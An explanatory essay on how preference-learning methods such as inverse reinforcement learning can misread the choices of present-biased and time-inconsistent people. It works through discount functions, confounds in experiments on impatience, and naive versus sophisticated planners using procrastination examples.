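# Inferring values from short-sighted and time-inconsistent people

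## Why impatient and inconsistent choices mislead a preference learner

Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning engineers all use preference inference, the attempt to work out what people value from what they choose. Most of their methods assume that people choose roughly what is best by their own standards. A person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette breaks that assumption. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to separate predicting what someone will do from knowing what they value. A program with a month of the smoker's history might predict nearly every cigarette. If it also treated her smoking as a record of what she wants, it would conclude that she likes being a smoker and would help her keep smoking.

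Engineers already infer preferences on a very large scale. Google Maps researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%, according to Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Drivers probably don't regret their routes the way smokers regret cigarettes, so assuming that people choose sensibly may do little harm there, but it does more elsewhere. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this assumption a big limitation, though they focus on people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying genre after genre. They add that developers train language models on human preferences in a broadly similar way.

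### From choices to values

A reward function (economists call it a utility function) gives each outcome a number, before any adjustment for delay. The pleasure of one cigarette might score 8 and the harm it does later might score −10.

A sequential decision problem adds states, actions and transitions. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the smoker at her desk with four cigarettes left and a strong craving. An action is something she can do, such as lighting one or waiting. A transition is the rule, possibly involving chance, that leads from a state and an action to the next state. If she lights a cigarette, the next state is three cigarettes and a weaker craving. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, researchers call the problem a Markov decision process.

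The learner also needs a planner model, an assumed rule for how a person turns a reward function into actions. A model of a flawless planner, who always takes the best action, could not explain even one odd choice. Researchers therefore usually assume softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × expected value). The number α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With α = 1, she smokes about 95% of the time if the expected value of smoking is 3 higher than that of waiting, and half the time if the two are equal.

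Inverse planning, or inverse reinforcement learning, uses the planner model in reverse to infer rewards from actions. The learner calculates how probable each candidate reward function makes the observed actions, and shifts its belief towards those that fit them best. Suppose smoking is worth 3 more than waiting under one candidate and 2 less under another. The first gives each cigarette a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.12, so every cigarette multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about eight. Ten cigarettes in a row take the learner from even odds to roughly a billion to one. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the planner model, and more data of the same kind would only make the learner more confident.

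### Three discount functions and a reversal

The planner model in that calculation left out how the smoker weighs delay. A discount function D(t) is the weight a person gives now to a reward that arrives after a delay t. Three forms dominate the literature:

- Exponential: D(t) = δᵗ, with δ at most 1. Each further period shrinks the weight by the same proportion.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). The weight falls steeply at short delays and slowly at long ones, and a larger k means more impatience.
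- Beta-delta, also called present bias or quasi-hyperbolic discounting: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later period. The extra factor β, below 1, applies equally to everything that isn't happening now.

If the smoker has β = ½ and δ = 1, the pleasure of a cigarette in her hand counts in full and the harm counts half, so smoking scores 8 − 5 = 3 and she smokes 95 times in 100. For next week's cigarettes, pleasure and harm both count half, so smoking scores 4 − 5 = −1 and she would rather not smoke them. Before any discounting, a cigarette is worth 8 − 10 = −2 to her, which is exactly the second candidate that the learner rejected at a billion to one.

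In the textbook example of such a conflict, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but also prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Thirty days later, when the 100 dollars is available immediately, she switches and takes it. The table shows the present value of each payment under each discount function, counting one dollar as one unit of reward.

| Discount function | 100 now | 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 31 days |
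|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 100 | 99 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 100 | 77 | 70 | 77 |

Changing δ would not make the exponential discounter reverse her choice. She takes 100 dollars now over 110 dollars a day later if 100 > 110δ. At thirty days the condition is 100δ³⁰ > 110δ³¹, which is the same condition once both sides are divided by δ³⁰. So she takes the smaller sum in both cases or in neither. The hyperbolic discounter reverses whenever k is above 0.1. The beta-delta discounter reverses whenever βδ is below 10/11 and δ is above 10/11.

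The hyperbolic and beta-delta discounters also switch at different times. With k = 1, the hyperbolic discounter values the two payments equally nine days before the smaller one is due, and after that she prefers the 100. The beta-delta discounter switches only when the smaller payment is immediate.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes people abandon their own plans. Today, a date n + 1 periods away counts D(n+1)/D(n) as much as a date n periods away. When the earlier date arrives, the later one is one period away and counts D(1) as much. A person keeps to her plans only if these two ratios are equal for every n, so each further period must shrink the weight by the same factor, which makes D(n) = D(1)ⁿ. With the hyperbola above, the ratios are 31/32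 when the earlier date is thirty days away and 1/2 when it arrives.

Weights that depend on the date itself, rather than on how far away it is, produce no conflict. Strotz gives the example of champagne on his birthday, which he may prize because of the date. He would give it the same special weight in March as in September. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) makes the point more generally. Exponential weights are sufficient for consistency but not necessary, because a person is consistent if their successive selves all share one set of weights for calendar dates, whatever shape those weights have.

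Strotz drew a discount curve that drops quickly and then levels off, but gave no formula for it. He thought it typical of most people, who resolve to quit smoking "after the week-end". The psychologist George Ainslie developed the idea into a theory of impulsiveness in *Specious Reward* (1975). Ainslie (2012) recounts in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that the theory also drew on Richard Herrnstein's matching law, the finding that subjects divide their choices between two streams of reward in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate the rewards are. If value is proportional to immediacy, it is inversely proportional to delay, so the curve is a hyperbola. The formula 1/(1 + kt) comes from James Mazur.

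Economists found the hyperbola awkward to work with. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrowed the beta-delta form from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how one generation cares about the next, and applied it to one person's conflicts over time. This form keeps the sharp drop in value after the present and most of the convenience of exponential weights. It became the standard model in behavioural economics, though Ainslie objected, partly because of how it values distant rewards. Suppose four rewards of 10 are spaced ten time units apart, and each curve is set so that the first reward is worth 1.0 at a distance of ten units. Ainslie calculates that the four together are worth 2.15 under the hyperbola and 1.11 under exponential weights, which the beta-delta curve also uses beyond the present. Somebody who discounts hyperbolically can therefore care a good deal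 about a long run of distant rewards, and a learner that fits a beta-delta curve to her short-delay choices would miss this.

Experiments have found reversals in both people and rats. The economist Frank Schilbach's lecture course *Psychology and Economics* (2020) includes a study by Read and van Leeuwen in which 74% of subjects picked fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70% picked chocolate when choosing for the same day. Ainslie's *Procrastination* (2010) describes an experiment by Marvin Deluty and colleagues in which rats could avoid a five-second shock by accepting a half-second one first. The rats rarely accepted the short shock when it was immediate, but accepted it at least half the time when it was 20 to 60 seconds away. A reversal in people may not always reveal a preference about time, since other factors, such as doubt about ever receiving the later reward, can produce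 similar choices.

### Four patterns that look alike

Present bias, steady impatience, a short planning horizon and random error can each produce a similar record of skipped workouts or smoked cigarettes, but each misleads a preference learner differently.

A steadily impatient person has a low δ and sticks to her plans. Schilbach's example is Amy, who can write a term paper today at a cost of 1 and gain a free evening worth 4/3 later, with a daily δ of 0.9. She writes it if the evening is one or two days off and refuses if it is three days off. A learner that ignores discounting and sees only the refusal would conclude that a free evening is worth less than 1 to her, when she refused because of the delay. Amy is still consistent, since she would make the same choice about the same trade a month in advance. Steady impatience is also hard to reconcile with people's choices about the near future.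 The students in Schilbach's class wanted, on average, $120 in two weeks in place of $100 now. At a constant discount rate, someone with those preferences would be indifferent between $100 now and almost $2 trillion in five years.

A present-biased person's choice depends on how soon the session is. Suppose the effort of a gym session is worth −2 to her and the later health benefit is worth 3, with β = ½ and δ = 1. She values today's session at −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so she stays home, but she values next week's at ½(−2 + 3) = 0.5, so she signs up. A learner that assumes she is patient sees her skip today's session and infers that the health benefit is worth less than 2 to her. A learner that allows for exponential discounting would instead infer that she gives later health less than two-thirds of its full weight, and would wrongly predict that she turns down next week's session too. The learner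 also has to know when each pleasure and pain arrives. Ericson and Laibson note that the same β leads to too much exercise in the presumably rare person who enjoys the exertion itself.

A short planning horizon limits how far ahead a person looks, whatever she cares about. Suppose a chess novice takes a pawn and loses her queen three moves later. A learner that assumes full foresight would infer that she values pawns more than queens, though she would choose the queen if offered the two directly. Pointing out the trap changes her move. Information doesn't help in the same way with present bias, because a smoker who wants to quit usually knows already that smoking damages the lungs.

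Standard methods allow for random error but no other deviation from optimal choice. Without that allowance, if someone pressed the wrong button on a vending machine, a learner would infer that she preferred the crisps she got. Softmax noise does little damage over many choices, because a person is always more likely to pick the better of two options, so the one she picks most often is the one she values most. Under systematic bias, the option she picks most often may not be the one she values most.

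Evans and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent who eats out three times, ending up twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Their own model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. This only weakly favors the opposite conclusion, as it should with three observations.

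These errors affect whatever the learner does next. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) considers people whose behaviour comes from two interacting decision systems. A learner that treats such a person as a single rational actor can infer the wrong goals and recommend interventions that leave the person worse off.

### The order of the work

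The first step is to check what caused a preference reversal in the data, because a reversal with some other cause is no reason to include present bias in the model. The second is to choose a planner model, including whether the person foresees her own lapses (a sophisticated planner) or wrongly expects to keep to her plans (a naive one). The learner can invert the model and estimate rewards only after both steps.

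How often someone smokes isn't enough to determine both her values and her bias. A smoker with a pleasure of 8, a later harm of 10 and β = ½ smokes exactly as often as one with a pleasure of 3, no harm and no bias, so observing more of their smoking won't tell them apart. That requires other kinds of choice, such as whether a smoker would pay today to have no cigarettes in the house tomorrow.

Even a complete account of her preferences doesn't settle whether to serve the ones she has on Sunday night or the ones she has with a lighter in her hand. Strotz saw no neutral way to decide, since he held that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". But he was willing to trust a person's judgement about her own future as long as none of the dates involved was close.

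## Checking whether measured impatience is a time preference

A person whose choice between 100 dollars sooner and 110 dollars later reverses as the payments get closer may want immediate rewards more than later ones. She may also doubt that the later money will arrive, misjudge what it will be worth to her, or find the comparison hard to work out. A learner that assumes present bias in all of these cases will misinterpret the choices of many of the people it observes.

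### The case for a real preference

Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused preferences" for people's general tendency to choose immediate pleasure more often than they would if every consequence of the same choice were equally delayed. They avoid the word "bias" because it prejudges whether the behaviour is a mistake.

Reversals tend to be towards the present. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) cites two experiments on money in which a little under half of the subjects were inconsistent. About 60% of the inconsistencies were towards the present in one experiment, and 80% in the other. Careless answers alone should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction. Other experimenters have found inconsistency with squirts of juice and soda, which a subject can't save or lend. How people discount money also predicts other behaviour, including how much they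 save and exercise.

This is decent evidence of a systematic pattern, but weaker evidence for present bias in particular, because several other mechanisms also lead people to favour the present.

### Doubt about the delayed payment

Suppose someone has no time preference but thinks any delayed payment has a 90% chance of arriving. To her, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 110 = 99, so she takes 100 now. When both payments are delayed, she compares 0.9 × 100 = 90 with 0.9 × 110 = 99 and waits for the larger one. A present-biased person with β = 0.9 and δ = 1 would value these payments the same way, so asking more questions of this kind would never distinguish the two.

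An experimenter can separate time preference from distrust of the later payment by changing how reliable the payments are while keeping their dates fixed. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger did this in an experiment that Augenblick and colleagues describe. When the sooner payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of arriving, subjects favoured the sooner one. When the sooner payment had a 50% chance and the later one 40%, subjects looked more patient, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the sooner one. Certainty seems to attract people beyond its effect on the expected payment, so even slight distrust could look like substantial present bias.

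The doubt may also grow with the delay. If a reward is lost at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate, its chance of surviving for a time t is exp(−λt), which is exponential discounting. The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked in 1998 what happens when the person doesn't know λ. Suppose her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the survival chance over those beliefs gives

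∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* presents this as a reason for a sensible decision-maker to discount hyperbolically. The discount curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time probably never had a high risk of being lost.

But someone who reasons this way need not abandon her plans. If thirty days pass without a loss, she should lower her estimate of the hazard. By Bayes' rule, the mean of her estimate falls from k to k/(1 + 30k), which is 1/31 if k was 1. She then values 110 dollars tomorrow at 110 × 31/32, or about 107, so she waits for it. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values it at 55 and takes the 100 dollars today. Someone who merely distrusts the payer can also keep to her plans, because if her 10% doubt was about the payer's honesty, seeing the payer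 turn up on day thirty with the cash removes most of it.

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's idea on 31 students in Tokyo. The students chose between hypothetical sums now and 1,000 yen after delays of up to 25 years, then estimated their chance of receiving the delayed money. Their estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, and students whose estimates fell faster also discounted delayed rewards more steeply. But students who discounted rewards more at given odds were not significantly more impatient, and Takahashi and colleagues concluded that caution doesn't explain the discounting. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a real correlation, so Sozou's idea could still be a partial explanation.

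### A blurred view of the future

In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) describe a person who is perfectly patient and expects to be paid, but can't tell how much she will enjoy the reward. Her past experience of such rewards gives her a prior belief about its value u, with mean μ and variance σᵤ². She also imagines the reward and gets a noisy impression, s = u + ε. The noise averages zero, and its variance grows in proportion to the delay, as σ²t. Bayes' rule then gives her best estimate:

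E[u | s] = μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σ²t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/σᵤ².

If μ is zero, the average estimate of a reward worth u is D(t) × u. With α = 0.1, a reward worth 3 seems worth 1.5 from ten periods away. This happens because she can't judge distant rewards well and sensibly falls back on what such things are usually worth, not because she gives later pleasure less weight.

Her choices reverse as the dates approach because rewards become clearer as they get closer. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who knows everything except that her forecasts are noisy would fit a standard choice model to her decisions and recover 1/(1 + αt) as her discount function. A preference learner could make the same mistake and conclude that she cares less about her future, even though a better description of the future would change her choice.

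The model predicts that people become more patient when they know the subject well, have time to think or have a lot at stake. Monkeys seem to discount at 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when a task with the same timing resembles foraging. The model also allows a reward to look better from further away, which no ordinary discount function allows. This happens, for example, when a reward is worth ½ but rewards of its kind are usually worth 1.

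People with noisy foresight would also never pay to remove an option, because they expect their later selves to know more. Demand for commitment is therefore evidence that noisy foresight isn't the full explanation. A learner can infer little from a lack of demand, since naive present-biased people don't want commitment either.

### Errors about length and arithmetic

People also respond too little to the length of a delay. Daniel Read reported in 2001 that discounting is subadditive, meaning that people discount less over one long interval than over the same interval cut into parts. Suppose someone takes 20% off a payment for any six-month wait, whenever it starts, and 30% off for a year. She then values a payment six months away at 80% of its face value and one a year away at 70%. An analyst who asked only about those two payments would infer that she takes only 12.5% off for the second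 six months, and a beta-delta fit would give β = 0.91. But if asked about the second six months directly, she would take off 20% again, so she has no special attachment to the present.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether the difficulty of the calculation could produce the whole hyperbolic pattern. They gave 500 subjects ordinary questions about delayed money and "atemporal mirrors", in which nothing is delayed. A subject valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% and payable immediately, instead of $50 in 12 months. The right answer is $30.64, and any other answer could only lose the subject money.

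Subjects undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, the same pattern researchers find with real delays. The implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year in the delay questions and by 4.8 in the mirrors. When Enke and colleagues fitted a beta-delta model to the mirrors, they recovered the true δ of 0.96, along with a β of 0.85 that measured only mistakes, because the task involved no waiting.

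People's answers in the two tasks correlated at 0.34, after allowing for the type of question. In a separate group, β was 0.87 for choices subjects were fully confident in and 0.72 for choices they had doubts about. Describing the sums or dates as algebra problems, with 25 seconds to answer, made the pattern stronger. Enke and colleagues estimate that errors cause at least 90% of the decline in impatience as delays get longer. The estimate comes from comparing confident, consistent choices with all the others, and the two sets may differ in other ways. The mirrors are better evidence because they remove time preference by design.

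Their experiments leave some room for real present bias. In a front-end delay test, the experimenter delays both payments by the same length of time. The gap between them doesn't change, so insensitivity to its length can't produce the result. Delaying both payments by four to six months lowered annual impatience by about 4 percentage points in the ordinary questions and raised it by about the same amount in the mirrors. Uncertain subjects showed no larger effect than confident ones. The effect was real but much smaller than the curve-fitted β suggests. The test also wouldn't rule out distrust, since delaying an immediate payment makes that payment doubtful too, though in the ordinary questions the experimenters told subjects to assume there was no risk.

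### Why money is a poor instrument

Discount functions apply to pleasures and pains, and someone may not enjoy money on the date she receives it. Ericson and Laibson trace the point to Frank Ramsey in 1928. If a person can borrow or lend at an annual rate r, she should be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because she can exchange one for the other.

Suppose a subject can have 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow. If she has a credit card, she should choose the 110 however present-biased she is, because she can put 100 dollars of spending on the card today and have money left after repaying it tomorrow. If subjects reason this way, their choices reveal the interest rates they face and little about their patience.

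Many experimenters reply that subjects don't reason like this and instead "narrowly bracket", treating each laboratory payment as if they were going to spend it on the day it arrived. *How soon is now?*, by Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, notes that several studies support this reply but that more recent evidence has called it into question. Bank transactions alone usually aren't enough for a learner to distinguish people who bracket narrowly from people who don't.

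### Experiments on money and on effort

In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) had subjects divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, at several interest rates, instead of choosing between two payments. The divisions show how quickly extra money loses value to a person as the payment grows, which can be mistaken for impatience when choices are all-or-nothing. The experimenters also made payments on every date equally reliable and equally troublesome to collect. Under these conditions, they found no present bias on average (β of about 1).

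One objection was that their "immediate" payments reached subjects' mailboxes by 5 p.m., which may not count as immediate. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with 494 people in Kenya, using transfers to mobile phones. They found present bias when the money arrived right after the session, with β estimated at 0.90 to 0.92, but found none when it arrived at the end of the business day.

Augenblick and colleagues compared money with unpleasant work in a seven-week experiment at Berkeley. The tasks were transcribing blurred Greek letters and completing rows of Tetris. In the first week, subjects divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, when the work was due, they divided the same tasks again. The exchange rate varied, so one task done in the second week might replace half a task in the third, or one and a half. Everyone who finished received $100 in the final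 week, so the choices affected only the timing of the work. Subjects also had to do a few tasks every week, so postponing work never spared them from logging in.

To estimate β, they assumed that the cost of doing e tasks in addition to the 10 compulsory ones is (e + 10)^γ, with γ above 1 because each further task is more tiresome. A person who minimises her total discounted cost satisfies

log[(e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10)] = [log β × N + 7 log δ + log p]/(γ − 1),

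where e₁ and e₂ are the sooner and later tasks, p depends on the exchange rate, and N is 1 if the sooner work is due today and 0 otherwise. Changes in the exchange rate identify γ. The shift between the two weeks' answers at the same exchange rate identifies β.

On average, the 80 subjects in the main analysis assigned 26.6 tasks to the sooner date when they chose in advance and 24.1 when they chose on the day. Their choices gave a β of 0.89 for work. When the same people divided cash they could collect on the spot, their β was 0.97, or 0.99 when the analysis used only three-week delays. Immediate cash in Berkeley produced much less present bias than immediate transfers in Kenya. Easier access to credit might explain the difference, but that is a guess.

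Present bias over money and present bias over work were almost uncorrelated across individuals (−0.05). Classifying people simply as present-biased or not, with data from a second round of the experiment, gave a correlation of 0.24. A learner's estimate of someone's β from her finances would therefore be of little use for interpreting her unfinished chores.

In the fourth week, subjects could choose to make their advance plan very likely to count. When this was free, 59% accepted, and those who did had earlier postponed an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the rest. We wouldn't expect this link from noisy foresight alone. But about nine in ten subjects refused to pay even 25 cents for the commitment, so either their preference for it was weak or the stakes were too small to matter.

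These estimates for work may understate present bias. Each choice a Berkeley subject made on the day of the work had only a 9% chance of taking effect, because a random draw picked one of many. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, both two days ahead and when the work was imminent. The workers showed far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. People outside laboratories usually get what they choose, so a β borrowed from the literature may make them look less present-biased than they are.

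*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used Andreoni and Sprenger's method. People were present-biased on average, though estimates varied a great deal and researchers had modestly over-reported the bias. The type of reward was the main source of variation, but its effect weakened after correction for selective reporting. In the money studies, the wait for the supposedly immediate payment also affected the estimates, as in Kenya.

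Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies and a wider range of methods:

| Reward | Average β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Money, corrected for selective reporting | 0.938 | 0.905 to 0.972 |
| Everything other than money | 0.750 | 0.643 to 0.857 |

The average β for effort fell between those for money and for other rewards such as real consumption. With δ close to 1, a person with the average β for money values 110 dollars tomorrow at about 103 and waits for it, so she wouldn't show the textbook reversal, though someone with a β of 0.75 for money would. The average for money is also closer to 1 than the 0.85 that Enke and colleagues obtained from arithmetic errors alone. The methods differ, so this doesn't show that the money effect is all error, but the effect is poor evidence of what someone values, and the evidence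 from food, drink and work is better.

### Following the same person over time

Most of these experiments compare answers that a person gives on a single day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that such comparisons tend to run together. They are easiest to see with three questions:

- A, asked today: 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow?
- B, also asked today: 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31?
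- C, asked 30 days from now: 100 dollars that day or 110 the day after?

Stationarity means that the answers to A and B match, so adding the same delay to both payments doesn't change the person's answer. Time invariance means that A and C match, so her attitude to a given delay doesn't depend on when she is asked. Time consistency means that B and C match. Only this comparison shows whether she keeps to her plan, because B and C concern the same payments on the same dates.

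If any two of the properties hold, so does the third. A researcher who asks only A and B, and finds a mismatch, can infer inconsistency only by assuming invariance, which often fails. A student who is short of cash until payday may take the 100 today, plan to wait next month, and then wait as planned. Her answers to A and B differ, but she is consistent. The same is true of a person who learns that a reward is safer than she feared. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that consistency has some appeal as a standard for preferences and that stationarity has none.

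Halevy followed subjects over time and found that at least half were time consistent, meaning that they kept to their earlier choices. Only three-quarters of these consistent subjects gave stationary answers, meaning that their choice between an earlier and a later reward stayed the same when both were delayed equally. About half of the inconsistent subjects also gave stationary answers. A one-day test can't observe whether people keep to their plans, so it classifies them as inconsistent if their answers aren't stationary. If exactly half of a group of 100 people were consistent, the test would classify about 38 as inconsistent, including about 13 who would keep to their plans. It would also miss 25 of the 50 inconsistent people.

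A mismatch between B and C doesn't prove present bias, because noisy foresight also produces one, and so can a chance change in what the person wants that day. Following people over time rules out explanations that answers from a single day can't, but the learner also needs to know what changed between observations.

### A checklist for a dataset

- **What does the person receive, and when does she enjoy or suffer it?** Dates of payment are a poor substitute for dates of consumption. Records of effort or food are better, and a β from one kind of reward may not carry over to another.
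- **Is anything truly immediate?** If every option is delayed, β multiplies all of them and cancels out, so the data can't identify it. A payment due this afternoon may count as delayed.
- **Is each date equally reliable and convenient?** If not, the model needs a separate probability of payment or a cost of collection. Otherwise the discount function will absorb both.
- **Do delays of the same length start on different dates?** If all of them start today, insensitivity to length will look like present bias.
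- **Does the person answer the same question the same way twice?** In one of Enke and colleagues' experiments, 60% of repeated decisions changed. If β moves towards 1 among the steadier answers, errors were probably producing some of the apparent bias.
- **Is there a choice made in advance and another made when the same options fell due?** Without such pairs, the data can support a claim about stationarity, but they can't test consistency.
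- **What did she learn between the two choices?** A new bill, a better idea of the task or proof that the payer is honest can each justify a change of mind.
- **Did she ever limit her own later options, with nothing else to gain from it?** If she did, noisy foresight can't be the whole explanation. If she didn't, present bias is still possible.

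## Choosing between naive, partially naive and sophisticated planners

Even if a person's records pass these checks and her discount parameters are known to be β = ½ and δ = 1, a learner can't predict from these parameters alone when she will write a report due in four days. She may put it off today if she expects to write it tomorrow, but not if she expects to leave it until the last minute. The discount function doesn't include these expectations, so the modeller must also specify what she believes she will do later.

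Strotz distinguished people who recognise their own inconsistency from people who don't, but formally analysed only the first kind. According to Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's *Present Bias* (2015), most economists after him did the same, partly because they thought naive people would behave in "crazy" ways. *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), by the same two economists, analysed the same simple tasks for both kinds of people and found very different results.

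### What each planner believes

In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the belief with one number, β̂ (beta-hat), which is the β a person expects to have in every future period. They assume she is certain of it, even if she is wrong.

In state s she chooses the action a that maximises

u(s, a) + βδ E[V(s′)],

where u(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E averages over chance. V is the value of the future she expects, which *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls the perceived long-run value:

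V(s) = u(s, â) + δ E[V(s′)].

Here â is the action she expects to take when she reaches state s. She predicts it by maximising

u(s, a) + β̂δ E[V(s′)].

V contains no factor of β, because the first equation applies β once to the whole future. If there is a deadline, a modeller can solve the equations backwards from the last day.

- A **naive** planner has β̂ = 1. She thinks her present bias will be gone tomorrow.
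- A **sophisticated** planner has β̂ = β and predicts her later choices correctly.
- A **partially naive** planner has β̂ between β and 1. She expects some present bias, but less than she will have.

A consistent planner has β = β̂ = 1.

These equations leave out the resolute planner, who chooses a complete plan on the first day, while subject to present bias, and carries it out whatever she feels later. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Strotz had argued against it, seeing nothing rational in following an old plan merely because it was once the best one. He thought someone who foresees the conflict should either bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she would follow, which is what a sophisticated planner does. A learner doesn't have to settle that argument, since some people may keep their resolutions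 whether or not doing so is rational. It would need the date of a resolute planner's plan, though, because the plan favours the day she made it.

### One report, four days

O'Donoghue and Rabin's best-known example is a report that someone must write on one of four Saturdays. Writing it means missing that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost is 3 on day 1, 5 on day 2, 8 on day 3 and 13 on day 4. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it cancels out of every comparison. With β = ½ and δ = 1, today's cost counts in full and later costs count half:

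| Seen from | Write on day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Day 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Day 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |

A consistent planner compares the undiscounted costs and writes the report on day 1.

The naive planner sees on day 1 that writing the report tomorrow would feel like a loss of 2.5 instead of 3, so she goes to the film. On day 2 she compares 4 with 5 in the same way and plans to write it on day 3. On day 3 she compares 6.5 with 8 and waits again. She writes the report on day 4 and misses the film she most wanted to see.

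The sophisticated planner reasons backwards. On day 3 she would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. So on day 2 she knows that if she waits, she won't write the report until day 4. That feels like 6.5, and writing at once feels like 5, so she would write it at once. On day 1 she therefore knows that if she waits, she will write it on day 2. That feels like 2.5, which is less than 3, so she waits and writes it on day 2. The resolute planner also writes it on day 2, because that was the best date as seen from day 1.

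If the learner sees only that someone wrote the report on day 4, its estimate of her present bias depends on which planner it assumes. A naive planner waits until day 4 whenever β is below 0.6. A sophisticated planner does so only if β is below 3/13, or about 0.23, because on day 1 she would have to prefer a guaranteed cost of 13 on day 4 to a cost of 3 now. Explaining the delay with exponential discounting would require a weekly δ of about 0.61 or less, as Bushong (2025) calculates in *Making Choices over Time*. A constant rate this steep becomes absurd over a year, as it did for the students who wanted $120 in two weeks in place of $100 now.

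### A little naivety can be enough

Sarver (2024) solves the same task for every possible β̂, keeping β at ½, in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. On day 1 the person expects her day-3 self to compare a cost of 8 now with 13β̂, and to write the report if β̂ is at least 8/13, or about 0.615. If she expects to write it on day 3, she predicts that her day-2 self will compare 5 with 8β̂ and write it only if β̂ is at least 0.625. If she expects not to write it on day 3, she predicts that her day-2 self will compare 5 with 13β̂ and write it immediately.

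| β̂ | When she expects to write it if she waits on day 1 | When she writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 to 1 | Day 2 | Day 4 |
| 8/13 to 0.625 | Day 3 | Day 1 |
| 0.5 to 8/13 | Day 2 | Day 2 |

In the narrow middle band, she expects that if she waits, she will write the report on day 3. That feels like a cost of 4, so she writes it now at a cost of 3. She is wrong, because on day 3 she would wait until day 4, but the mistake leads her to write the report on the day that is best by her long-run preferences. If β̂ rises from 0.62 to 0.63, she writes it on the last day instead of the first.

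A person with β̂ = 0.625 foresees three-quarters of her present bias, yet she finishes as late as someone who foresees none of it. A modeller therefore can't treat partial naivety as a rough average of full naivety and full sophistication.

Much smaller errors can matter in other tasks. Sarver proves that in any given task, a person whose β̂ is close enough to β behaves exactly like a sophisticate. But for any error, however small, he can also construct a task in which it makes the person procrastinate until the last day. If the reward is constant, this happens whenever each day's cost is between 1/β̂ and 1/β times the previous day's. Suppose β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.51, and the person has eleven days to do a job whose cost starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.97 a day. Each day before the last, she prefers to wait one more day because she expects to do the job tomorrow. She finally does it on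 the last day at a cost of about 880, while a sophisticate with the same β does it on the first day at a cost of 1.

This can happen even if costs don't grow. Bushong imagines spending 120 minutes learning software shortcuts that would save 10 minutes on every later day. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.999, doing it today is worth 8,871 minutes to the person, and doing it tomorrow is worth 8,874. A naive planner postpones it every day and never does it, although she would spend 24 hours on it today if the only alternative were never doing it.

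Suppose there is also a quick fix that takes one minute and saves 9.5 minutes a day. If this were the only option, she would do it immediately. When both are available, she plans each day to do the better one tomorrow, so she never does either. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove in *Choice and Procrastination* that an attractive new option can stop a person from acting at all, and that people may procrastinate more over important goals than unimportant ones. A learner that assumed she was time-consistent would infer from her inaction that saving 9.5 minutes a day isn't worth one minute of her time.

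### When foresight makes things worse

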